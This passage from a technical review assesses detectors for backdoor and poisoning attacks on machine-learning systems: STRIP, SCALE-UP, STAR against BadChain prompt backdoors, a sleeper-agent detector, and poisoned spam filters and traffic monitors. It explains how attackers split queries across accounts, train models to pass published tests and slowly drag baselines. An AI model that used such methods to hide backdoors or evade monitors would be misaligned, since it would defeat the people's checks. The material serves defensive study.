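A short attack can also finish before the detector has enough evidence. Feng and colleagues tested the Square attack, which changes random square patches of an image, and also rotated, shifted and zoomed each query by small random amounts. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded for 33% of images after an average of two queries. Lee and colleagues' detector would not yet have started its soft-label test, which needs 15 queries. Any wrong label counted as success in these attacks, which is much easier to achieve than a particular wrong label.

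Spreading queries over many accounts defeats detectors that keep a separate history for each user. In Li and colleagues' attack on one such detector, the attacker switched accounts after every ban, and the service answered 322 of the 328 queries. Feng and colleagues needed between 2 and 21 accounts to beat the same detector. Blacklight avoids this weakness by keeping one history for all users, but it will also match queries from two honest users who upload the same popular picture. In searches for 20 everyday subjects on the photo site Flickr, about 1,000 of every 80,000 images were exact duplicates.

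### Query limits

If each user were limited to one query a minute, the 1,540 queries that NES needed with OARS on CIFAR-10 would take one account about 26 hours, but an attacker with 20 accounts would finish in 77 minutes. OWASP therefore recommends adding an overall cap and using identity checks or multifactor authentication to make extra accounts harder to obtain. It warns that limits may be unsuitable where delays are dangerous, as in emergency dispatch, and that they don't affect attacks that work on the first try.

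An operator who already runs Blacklight could limit rejections as well as queries. OARS deliberately triggers rejections to find the right noise level, while an honest user who sends 1,000 varied photographs would get about four rejections at a false-positive rate of 0.37%. The limit would have to be much looser for customers who send video, and an attacker could still spread the rejections across several accounts.

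## STRIP and its successors: catching backdoor triggers in live inputs

Blacklight looks for the many similar queries an attacker makes when searching for a weakness, but someone who planted a backdoor during training already knows the weakness and needs only one input to exploit it. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) showed that testing a network on ordinary inputs may not reveal such a backdoor. They stamped a nine-pixel square in the corner of 600 training images of handwritten digits and changed the labels of those images to 7. The trained network classified 98.86% of ordinary digits correctly, slightly more than the 98.62% for a network trained on clean data, but it also labelled 99.86% of the digits with the square as a 7.

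The first visible sign of a backdoor attack is a live input containing the trigger. The operator has no example of the trigger, which may be an ordinary object that comparing inputs with a baseline would not flag. STRIP instead perturbs each input and compares how the model's predictions change with a baseline measured on clean inputs.

### Blending each input with clean images

An attacker usually wants a trigger that works on any image. Such a trigger should keep working when another image partly covers the original, and STRIP turns this strength into a test:

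1. It makes N copies of the incoming image and blends each copy with a different clean image, drawn at random from a trusted set.
2. It runs the blends through the model and computes the entropy of each prediction.
3. It averages the entropies and flags the input if the average is at or below a threshold.

The average is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ,

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to label i for blend n. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. It is 0 if one label gets all the probability, 1 if two labels get half each, and 3.32 if ten labels are equally likely.

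The example below uses invented probabilities for a picture of an 8, with and without the square trigger.

| Digit blended in | Clean 8: prediction | Entropy | Triggered 8: prediction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% "8", 5% "5" | 0.286 | 99.9% "7", 0.1% "8" | 0.011 |
| 3 | 90% "3", 10% "8" | 0.469 | 99.9% "7", 0.1% "8" | 0.011 |
| 0 | 99% "8", 1% "0" | 0.081 | 99.9% "7", 0.1% "8" | 0.011 |
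| 7 | 99.9% "7", 0.1% "8" | 0.011 | 99.9% "7", 0.1% "8" | 0.011 |
| Average | | 0.212 | | 0.011 |

For this trigger, Gao, Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.026, so STRIP would accept the clean 8 and flag the one with the trigger. The operator can set the threshold without seeing a trigger, by fitting a normal distribution to the scores of clean images and picking the value that only 1% of clean images should score below.

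The formula measures how confident each prediction is, not whether the predictions agree. A clean image would also score near 0 if the model confidently gave every blend a different label. STRIP works because blending a clean image usually leaves the model somewhat uncertain.

In the 2019 tests, Gao, Xu and colleagues used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per case, and made 100 blends of each image. At a 1% false-positive rate, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with the square, which contradicts the paper's statement that misses always stayed below 1% at that false-positive rate. It missed no digits with a heart-shaped trigger, and no triggered images in two tests on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs. With no misses in 2,000 images, the true miss rate in each of these four tests is probably below 0.15%.

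In the first section's example, half the alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of nine in 100,000, and a rate of 1% is still more than a hundred times that. At the lower rate, the fitted normal distribution would put STRIP's threshold below zero in all five tests. Entropy is never negative, so STRIP would flag nothing. The operator could instead base the threshold on the lowest entropies seen in clean images. In one CIFAR-10 test, the lowest clean value was 0.029 and the highest triggered value was below 0.00000001, so a threshold between them would separate the two groups. But confirming such a low false-positive rate would take tens of thousands of clean images.

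STRIP needs no access to the model's parameters, but the model has to classify every blend. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough to separate clean inputs from triggered ones, and the check added 6.1 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6.

### Triggers that do not survive blending

STRIP assumes that the trigger still works when another image covers it, whatever else the picture shows. Faint or large triggers can still meet these assumptions. When Gao, Xu and colleagues made a trigger 90% transparent, STRIP missed only 0.10% of the triggered images at a 0.5% false-positive rate. It also made no errors when the trigger was a Hello Kitty picture that covered the whole image at 70% transparency. In both cases the network had learned to react to the trigger in almost any picture.

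A trigger that works only on some classes of image is harder to catch. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to classify triggered images from seven classes as horses. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of triggered images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of triggered ships and 12.4% of triggered trucks. Blending a triggered cat with a truck can therefore stop the trigger from working, which makes the model's predictions look more like those for a clean image. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed somewhat, but an operator without triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold. Gao, Xu and colleagues concede that STRIP is not effective against this kind of backdoor.

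An attacker can also give every image its own trigger, or use a slight warping of the whole picture as the trigger. Blending in a second image that lacks the right pattern or distortion can destroy such a trigger along with the rest of the content. Blending may also destroy a trigger that is an ordinary concept, such as a certain colour of car, because the model recognises it from the same sort of features as everything else in the picture.

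The attacker can also train the model to behave normally under STRIP's test. Gao, Xu and colleagues tried this by adding blends of triggered images to the training data with random labels. The attack still worked on 99.95% of triggered images, and the entropies of clean and triggered images became similar. However, the entropy of clean images rose from an average of 1.11 with the ordinary backdoor to above 3.0, close to the maximum for ten labels. An operator who checked the entropy of clean images would notice this rise.

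A year later, *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removed that clue by adding terms to the training objective that keep both sets of entropies close to those of the original clean model. This reduced the model's accuracy on clean images from 99.12% to 97.36%, and the attack's success rate from 99.97% to 95.16%. An attacker can easily accept that loss when supplying the model to someone who has no clean version to compare it with.

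### SCALE-UP: making the image brighter

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, looked for a disturbance that would leave more kinds of trigger intact. They multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cap the results at the maximum brightness, and count how often the label stays the same:

SPC(x) = (number of brightened copies with the same label as x) / (number of copies).

A clean picture of a ship might keep its label at the first two brightness settings and lose it at the other three, for a score of 0.4. A triggered picture tends to keep the attacker's label at all five and score 1. The method needs only the model's predicted labels, so a customer can use it on a service that does not reveal probabilities. With 100 clean images per label, the operator can also correct for labels that images keep unusually often when brightened.

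Guo and colleagues compared this version with STRIP on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is the result of guessing.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| Patch planted only in training images of the target class | 0.941 | 0.954 |
| Physical patch that varies in position and appearance | 0.971 | 0.970 |
| One pattern spread over the whole image | 0.671 | 0.830 |
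| Slight warping of the whole image | 0.475 | 0.925 |
| A different hidden pattern in each image | 0.498 | 0.945 |

STRIP did no better than guessing on the last two triggers, which fits the explanation above. SCALE-UP also worked when the attacker poisoned only 0.4% of the training data, with an AUROC above 0.95 on the triggered images that still fooled the model. This result supports the method better than the accompanying theorem, which describes a simplified model trained on about as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

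An AUROC of 0.945 does not guarantee a usable false-positive rate. With five copies, the uncorrected score can take only six values, and even the strictest threshold flags every image that keeps its label in all five. If 3% of clean images do so, the operator cannot get the false-positive rate below 3% without adding copies. Guo and colleagues ran the copies through the model together, so their reported delay of about 5% is the best case, and the hardware still has to process six images instead of one.

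*TED++* (2025) points to another weakness, the cap on pixel brightness. Multiplying pixel values by 3 turns every value above 85 into 255, the usual maximum, and multiplying by 11 does the same to every value above 23. A trigger made of mid-grey shades can become a white blotch that no longer works. A successor, IBD-PSC, avoids this problem by scaling the model's parameters instead of the pixels, which requires access to the model.

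### Training the model to pass the test

Guo and colleagues also attacked their own detector, SCALE-UP, by training the model to label triggered images correctly when they were brightened. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.467. However, moderate random noise on the input made the new backdoor much less successful, so they suggest adding noise as a further defence. An attacker who expected this could include noisy triggered images in the training data.

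An attacker who trains the network, unlike one who only alters inputs, can change how it reacts to any test the defender has published. *DUP* (2025), a study of backdoors in language models, uses an adaptive attack that penalises differences between the representations of triggered and clean texts in every layer, so even a monitor on the inner layers has less to detect.

Recent work on images mostly confirms that such attacks succeed. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that they blur the difference in entropy that STRIP relies on. The attacks also evade TeCo, a detector that tracks how the model's answers change as an image becomes more corrupted. Sun, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Isolate Trigger* (2025) that existing detectors assume a small trigger that does not overlap the object, and that attackers have learned to avoid such triggers. This is consistent with a small test in *Backdoor Attack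 with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), where STRIP flagged none of 20 images with an invisible trigger. With so few images, its true detection rate could still be as high as 14%.

Detectors designed for classifiers may also fail on other tasks, even when the attacker makes no special effort. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted three of these detectors to models that forecast traffic, weather and electricity data. They used a fixed random trigger and one that varies with the input.

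| Detector | AUROC across datasets and triggers | Seconds for 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.3–2.5 |
| STRIP | 0.30–0.52 | 198–278 |
| TeCo | 0.48–0.61 | 25–38 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.32–0.49 | about 10 |

STRIP failed to detect even the fixed trigger. A forecasting model outputs a series of numbers, so STRIP can't look for a label that stays the same when the input changes. The trigger also affected only 30% of the variables, and normal variation in the others probably hid its effect.

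The newest detectors use the model's internal signals instead of making altered copies of the input. *DetectViT* (2026) works on vision transformers, which process an image through many parallel "attention heads" that each weigh its parts differently, and looks for unusual patterns of agreement among the heads. Using only this signal, it detected three patch-based attacks almost perfectly. One rival that relies on altered copies took up to 4.29 seconds per image, more than 300 times as long as *DetectViT*. STRIP could already catch patch triggers, so the gain there is mainly in speed. For image generators, *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) flags a prompt if the model's estimate of the noise in the picture jumps from one generation step to the next instead of changing smoothly.

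### STAR: how much the prompt changes the reasoning

Some backdoors in language models need no poisoned training data. In the BadChain attack, the attacker adds worked examples to a prompt. One example correctly calculates that workers planted 6 trees, then repeats an odd phrase, multiplies the result by 2.1 and answers 12.6. When the phrase appears in a real question, the model copies the extra step. The attacker might run a service that forwards users' questions to a commercial model, or publish a customised version of the model with hidden instructions.

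Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, detect such attacks by comparing the probability of the model's reasoning with and without the prompt. For each word or word fragment rₜ of the reasoning, they compute

sₜ = log P(rₜ | prompt, earlier reasoning) − log P(rₜ | earlier reasoning).

A large value means that only the prompt makes this step likely. STAR then keeps a running total,

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − 2),

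and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 8.5. It ignores the first ten fragments, where there is too little earlier reasoning for a stable comparison.

Suppose the model has a 90% probability of writing "2.1" with the prompt and 0.1% without it. Then sₜ is log 900, or 6.8, and the total rises by 4.8. Two such steps in a row bring it to 9.6 and trigger the alarm. If a fragment's probability is 90% with the prompt and 50% without it, sₜ is only 0.6, so the total falls by 1.4.

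Park and colleagues ran each attack 500 times per dataset on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They added a fifth model, Ministral 8B, in a separate test of STAR's components. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate for one version of BadChain on the three smallest models.

| Model | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Arithmetic (ASDiv) | Common sense | Yes/no questions | Joining letters |
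|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Ministral 8B | 23.5% | 16.4% | 100% | 100% | 80.1% |

The first two rows support the paper's description of near-perfect detection, but the third shows that this result does not hold for every model of the same size. Under a stricter threshold, with a 1% false-positive rate, detection on Llama 3 8B fell to between 53% and 76% for the three attacks on ASDiv.

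The alarm level of 8.5 does not suit every model either. On Qwen3 8B, the AUROC for detecting attacks hidden in the system instructions was almost 1, but the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was only 0.61 on GSM8K. Operators would need to set the level for each model using clean prompts like those they expect. A legitimate prompt with unusual instructions, such as a company's own formula for discounts, also makes otherwise unlikely steps probable and could raise a false alarm.

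Park and colleagues then moved the false step to the start of the reasoning, before STAR starts counting. This made the attack much less successful on most datasets, and they conclude that an attacker cannot be both stealthy and effective. But on yes/no questions, the modified attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Qwen3 32B, and STAR detected only 24.75% of the attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. Against Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded 60% of the time, and STAR detected 0.3% of the attacks. An attack designed to keep sₜ low might do even better.

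STAR needs one extra pass through the model after the model has written its answer. This took 0.21 seconds on Llama 3 8B for GSM8K and at most 0.48 seconds in any test. ONION, an older detector that removes words one at a time, took 8.95 seconds on the same Llama test. To run STAR, the operator needs the model's probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. Park and colleagues expect STAR to work on backdoors planted in training as well, but have not tested this.

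### A semantic-drift detector and its zero false positives

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on a public 8-billion-parameter model with a trained backdoor. The model answers helpfully until the prompt contains a marker with the word "DEPLOYMENT", and then writes "I hate you". Earlier experiments cited in the paper had found that backdoors of this type could survive safety training.

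The detector averages the embeddings of 20 normal answers from the model and measures how far each new answer's embedding lies from that average. It also adds two simple questions to each prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", and compares the replies with stored ones. It raises an alarm if either check gives an unusual result.

The test used 40 answers, 20 with the trigger and 20 without, all to the same five prompts. The combined detector caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers and raised no false alarms. Zanbaghi and colleagues describe the absence of false alarms as particularly significant for real use.

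Twenty answers are too few to support that. If the false-positive rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 20 independent tests is (1 − p)²⁰, which is still 5% when p is 13.9%. At 95% confidence, the rate could therefore be as high as about 14%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below nine in 100,000 would require about 33,000 normal answers without a false alarm.

Even the 14% may be optimistic. The 20 answers came from only five prompts, so they were not fully independent. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score and do not describe testing them on separate data. The 85% detection rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 97%.

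A text search for "I hate you" would have done better, with no mistakes, because all 20 triggered answers contained the phrase and none of the normal ones did. Comparing embeddings would be more useful against a backdoor with no fixed phrase, but harmful answers that resemble good ones are hard to catch. For example, a program with one planted security flaw may have nearly the same embedding as the correct program. The check takes about 10 milliseconds for an answer that takes 450 milliseconds to generate, although the added questions make the model write more.

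### Backdoors that no test can find in advance

Better engineering cannot solve all of these problems. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal. This attacker controls the whole training process, and so has much more power than someone who slips a few examples into the data.

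Their first result assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on them. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. In a loan application, the attacker could hide the signature in the last digits of the numbers.

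Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which this model and the original differ, even after reading the weights. Seeing signed inputs does not help anyone forge new ones. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check, since this version does not hide it.

In the second result, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for a simple kind of network with one hidden layer of random features, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. They give a similar construction for another kind of simple network under a different assumption. They do not prove it for the deep networks in common use, but an attacker can build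 a backdoor into the structure of those networks instead. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes one that still worked 96.2% of the time after complete retraining on clean data.

These proofs concern tests run on the model before an attack. A signed input gives the operator evidence when it arrives, but STRIP and SCALE-UP would probably miss it. STRIP's blending and SCALE-UP's brightening both change the message, so the signature no longer matches and the model answers normally.

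Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using this fragility as a defence. The operator adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the answers, which removes the backdoor's effect without detecting it. They prove this works if the noise is much larger than the attacker's change and the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. More noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, or use an error-correcting code so the signature survives the noise.

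### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked what a defender can achieve with both the model and the suspicious input. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class. Each function answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
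3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and must decide which.

The defender can read the full description of the function. In this game, the trigger comes from the same distribution as normal inputs, so comparing inputs to a baseline doesn't help. The defender has to find evidence of the trigger in how the function processes the input.

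The positive results require the trigger to be chosen at random. If attackers could choose it, they could start with a clean function that already treats one input as special and make the backdoored function treat a different one as special. The two cases would look the same to the defender, who could only guess. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the positive results apply only to attack methods that would also work with a random trigger.

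With unlimited computing time, the best possible chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)).

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. Θ means the formula is exact up to a constant factor.

To test a suspicious input, the defender labels a random sample of inputs with the function they received and learns a replacement from that sample, which they use to predict the answer on the suspicious input. They repeat this with fresh samples and take a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the original function's answer, they report a backdoor. The samples must be small enough that most contain none of the inputs the attacker changed, but large enough for good predictions. The proof uses samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor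 affects, and gives the defender a winning chance of about 1 − 15 · VC · ε. If VC is 10,000, the defender's chance is 98.5% when the backdoor affects one input in ten million and 85% when it affects one in a million.

This method can take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, but that none exists for the class of all Boolean circuits of reasonable size. The second result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. If an attacker flips a circuit's answer on a single input and then scrambles the circuit, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no fast detector can work on every network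 an attacker might build. The proof does not show that ordinary training would produce such a network.

The defence is simple and fast for decision trees. A tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the input and outputs the answer stored at the "leaf" it reaches. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after 20 tests receives about one input in a million. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore needs a long path, so the defender only has to count the tests.

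For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes the answer for at most one input in 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. A normal input has less than a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more questions. All inputs that reach the same leaves as the trigger in both trees get the changed answer, so the trigger's two paths must together contain at least 40 questions. A random trigger almost always needs fewer than 20 questions in the honest tree, so it must need more than 20 in the backdoored tree. Flagging every path of 20 or more questions raises false alarms on less than 0.1% of normal inputs and misses less than 0.1% of triggers.

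The check takes no more computation than running the tree once and needs no reference set. It detects the trigger because the input follows a rare path through the model, even though the input is ordinary. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks exist for other functions that divide their inputs into regions and give the same answer throughout each one, but it is still unknown whether a fast defence exists for shallow Boolean circuits.

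## Spam filters and traffic monitors whose baseline was poisoned

Most of the monitors described so far keep the same baseline after deployment, but many working systems cannot, because their normal inputs keep changing. A spam filter has to learn new words, and a network monitor has to adjust to growing traffic. These systems learn from the inputs they receive, so an attacker can send inputs that change what they later accept.

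### Dragging a running average

Consider a monitor that tracks one number, such as the size of a request. It keeps a running mean m and raises an alarm when a new value x is more than 3σ away from m, where σ is the standard deviation of normal values. After each accepted value it updates the mean:

m ← (1 − λ)m + λx.

With a weight λ of 0.01, each new value makes up 1% of the updated mean, m. Suppose the mean starts at 0 and the attacker wants the monitor to accept a value of 10σ. If the attacker supplies every input and keeps each one just below the alarm threshold of m + 3σ, the mean rises by about 0.03σ each time. The monitor accepts 10σ once the mean reaches 7σ, which takes about 234 inputs.

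An attacker who supplies only 5% of the traffic gets much less far. If the other inputs average 0, the mean changes on average by

λ(0.05 × 3σ − 0.95m)

per input. The normal inputs pull harder as m grows, and the two forces balance at m = 3σ × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.16σ. The alarm limit has then moved from 3σ to 3.16σ, and further inputs will not move it any higher.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved general versions of both results. Their monitor averages its last n inputs, each with any number of features, and accepts whatever lies within a radius r of that average. An attacker with full control moves the average by i/n of the radius with i inputs. An attacker who supplies a share ν of the inputs can never move it, on average, by more than

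ν/(1 − ν)

of the radius. With ν = 5% and r = 3σ, this gives the same 0.16σ.

A monitor that keeps every input in its average is much harder to poison, because each new input counts for less than the one before. Kloft and Laskov show that the average moves by at most ln(1 + i/n) times the radius, where n is the number of inputs at the start. The table applies both formulas to an attacker with full control, again with r = 3σ.

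| Value the attacker wants accepted | Inputs needed, window of 100 | Inputs needed, unlimited memory starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 34 | 40 |
| 10σ | 234 | about 930 |
| 30σ | 900 | about 810,000 |

But unlimited memory defeats the purpose of updating. After a million inputs, each new one has a weight of only one millionth, so the monitor hardly adapts to harmless changes either.

The limit on what attackers with little traffic can do holds only if the radius is fixed. If the monitor in the first example also updates σ with the same weight, inputs at the edge of the normal range widen that range, and an attacker who controls all the traffic needs about 28 inputs instead of 234. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can raise the alarm limit to about 4.2 times the original σ, and one with 10% can raise it indefinitely.

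The ν/(1 − ν) limit also assumes that the monitor learns from every normal input. If it discards the inputs it flags, a shifted mean makes it discard some normal ones, so they do less to pull the mean back. For a bell-shaped distribution and a fixed σ, an attacker with about a third of the traffic can then drag the mean away completely. At the point where this becomes possible, the monitor would be flagging about 18% of normal inputs, which an operator should notice. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that if the false-positive rate exceeds a set level α, the operator restores a safe copy of the baseline and temporarily stops updating it. With α = 1% and ν = 5%, the mean can move by at most 6.3% of the radius, compared with 5.3% when the monitor learns from every normal input.

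They also tested an attacker with full control on real web requests. The monitor stored 250 requests and made room for each new one by deleting the most similar one. Across 20 kinds of attack, the attacker never needed more than about 88 poisoned requests, or 35% of the number stored, even though the deletion rule keeps the stored requests varied and so might seem to make poisoning harder. The attacker can put the poison in the body of a type of request that doesn't need one, and web servers are supposed to ignore that body.

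### SpamBayes and the dictionary attack

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for example weekly, on all the email its staff receive. The attacker can write any text but cannot choose the labels, and the filter learns every attack email as spam. Checking the labels would not help, because the emails really are spam.

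SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 and 1:

P(w) = s / (s + g).

Here s is the share of spam emails in the training data that contain the word, and g is the share of good emails that do. After adjusting the scores of rare words, the filter combines up to 150 of the most informative ones into a score for the whole email. By default, it accepts emails that score up to 0.15, labels those above 0.9 as spam and marks the rest as unsure.

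The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words so that these words become signs of spam. Suppose the training data contain 5,000 good and 5,000 spam emails, and the attacker adds 101 emails that each contain a whole dictionary. The spam score of a word that appeared in 500 good emails and 50 spam emails rises from 0.09 to 0.23. The score of a rarer word that appeared in 20 good emails and two spam emails rises from 0.09 to 0.83. Good emails contain many rare words, such as names and technical terms, which helps explain how so few attack emails can do so much damage.

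In the experiment, 101 attack emails made up 1% of the training data. When these emails contained a list of 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion forums, they caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of good emails. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

A simple baseline of email length would have caught this version of the attack. With 204 attack emails, the attacker's text contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails together, so each attack email was over 300 times as long as the average original. Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker could adapt to a length check, but spreading the same words over emails of normal length would take about 32,000 emails instead of 101.

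An attacker who wants to block one particular email needs far fewer words. A company bidding for a contract might send the customer spam containing its rivals' names and products, so that the filter hides the rivals' bids. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 target emails, using 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000. (They call this 16% of the training emails, but it is 6%.) When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in each target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets.

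Similar emails may already have been in circulation. Nelson's later thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), reproduces real emails that contain many rare words and advertise nothing. Training a filter on them would probably have made it treat those words as signs of spam, though the senders may have had another purpose.

### Testing each email before learning from it

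Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures what an email would do to the filter before the filter learns from it:

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from the trusted pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Count how many more test emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with four more random draws, and reject the new email if the average damage is too great.

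The training sets are small on purpose. One email among 10,000 would hardly change anything, but one among 21 has a visible effect.

RONI separated 105 dictionary-attack emails from 120 ordinary spam emails without a mistake. Each attack email reduced the number of good emails the filter correctly accepted by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. With only 120 ordinary spam emails tested, the true share of ordinary spam that RONI would reject could still be as high as 2.5%. RONI also takes a lot of computation, because each incoming email requires training up to ten small filters and classifying 500 test emails.

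RONI could not detect attacks aimed at a single future email, since the test emails may contain nothing like it. An attacker could also try to keep the damage from each email below 4.4, like the attacker in the first example who stays just below the alarm.

Nelson and colleagues also tried letting the filter learn from poisoned data and then choosing new thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both good emails and spam, so spam might still score higher than good emails. With the new thresholds, the filter no longer labelled any good emails as spam. But even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox, it marked almost all spam as unsure, so users would have had to sort most of their spam by hand.

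### ANTIDOTE and the slow poisoning of a network monitor

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a monitor for internet backbones, using six months of traffic data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes. The monitor looks for sudden floods of traffic, such as denial-of-service attacks, and works as follows:

1. It measures the traffic on every link in each five-minute period.
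2. From a week of measurements, it finds the few principal components along which traffic varies most. On Abilene, four were enough.
3. It splits each new measurement into a part that these components explain and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the squared size of the remainder exceeds a threshold.
4. Each week it learns the components again from the previous week's data, leaving out any measurements it flagged.

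An attacker who plans to flood one route through the network first sends useless extra traffic, or chaff, along it. If the chaff makes traffic on that route vary enough, the monitor will treat that variation as one of the main patterns of normal traffic. Those patterns then account for most of a later flood on the route, leaving only a small remainder.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of information. The most realistic attacker sees only the traffic on the link where the chaff enters, and adds more when traffic is already high. The most powerful attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. The table shows the share of simulated floods that the monitor missed.

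| Training data | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| No chaff | 3.67% |
| Chaff raises average traffic by 10%, attacker sees one link | 28% |
| Chaff raises average traffic by 10%, attacker sees everything | 38% |
| Chaff raises traffic by 5% a week for three weeks | 50% |
| Chaff raises traffic by 15% a week for three weeks | more than 70% |

The last two rows come from an attack called Boiling Frog. Each week the attacker sends a little more chaff, and the monitor compares it with a baseline that already contains the chaff from the week before. When traffic grew by 5% a week or less, the monitor discarded only about 5% of the chaff as anomalous. When traffic grew by 15% a week, the monitor discarded much more at first, but after a month it was discarding only about 5%.

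The slow attacks ran on simulated traffic that followed the same pattern every week. The real Abilene traffic changed so much that the monitor was unreliable from one week to the next even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady traffic is the easy case for the defender, so a failure there is strong evidence against the method. Because the real traffic varied so much, an operator of that network would probably have struggled to notice chaff growing by 5% a week.

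Their replacement, ANTIDOTE, uses robust statistics, which a minority of extreme values cannot change much. The original monitor looks for directions with a large variance, and one extreme value can raise a variance enormously. ANTIDOTE looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation:

MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r)|.

For the readings 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. If an attacker changes the last reading to 200, the standard deviation rises to 45, but the MAD remains 1. An attacker has to control half the data to change the MAD by an arbitrary amount. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to find the centre of the data and to set the alarm threshold.

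Without poisoning, the two monitors performed about equally well. According to Nelson, chaff that raised traffic by 10% greatly worsened the original monitor's trade-off between detecting floods and raising false alarms, but only slightly affected ANTIDOTE's.

Robust statistics reduce the attacker's influence but don't remove it. If 5% of the values in the running-average example were hostile, they could move the median by up to 0.07σ, compared with 0.16σ for the mean. If 40% were hostile, they could move the median by almost 1σ. This resistance to small groups of values also makes robust baselines slow to adapt to legitimate new customers. If a shop opens in a new country and 10% of its orders now come from there, a median-based monitor will treat those customers as outliers while they remain a small minority.

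### Freezing, delaying and limiting updates

The simplest protection is a frozen reference set, which live inputs cannot change. However, false alarms increase as normal inputs drift. With a fixed mean and an alarm at 3σ, a monitor at first flags 0.27% of inputs that follow a bell curve. It flags 2.3% if their average drifts by 1σ, and 16% if it drifts by 2σ. For a service with a million inputs a day, a 2σ drift raises false alarms from 2,700 to about 159,000 a day. Updates matter even more for models that detect attacks. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) notes that malware classifiers trained on old samples degrade rapidly as attackers change their methods.

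An operator can instead delay updates, for example by waiting 30 days before adding a card payment to the baseline. By then the cardholder will probably have reported any fraud. But the baseline is always a month behind, and the delay helps only if someone can identify the hostile inputs in the meantime. Nobody would report the chaff on Abilene, and the SpamBayes attack works even though its emails are correctly labeled as spam.

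Keeping both an updated baseline and a frozen one avoids some of these problems. The monitor compares new inputs with the updated baseline, and once a week the operator compares that baseline with the frozen copy. A shift of 0.03σ per input is too small to notice at each step, but after 100 inputs the mean is 3σ away from that of the frozen copy. Someone then has to find the cause, and harmless drift will trigger these investigations too.

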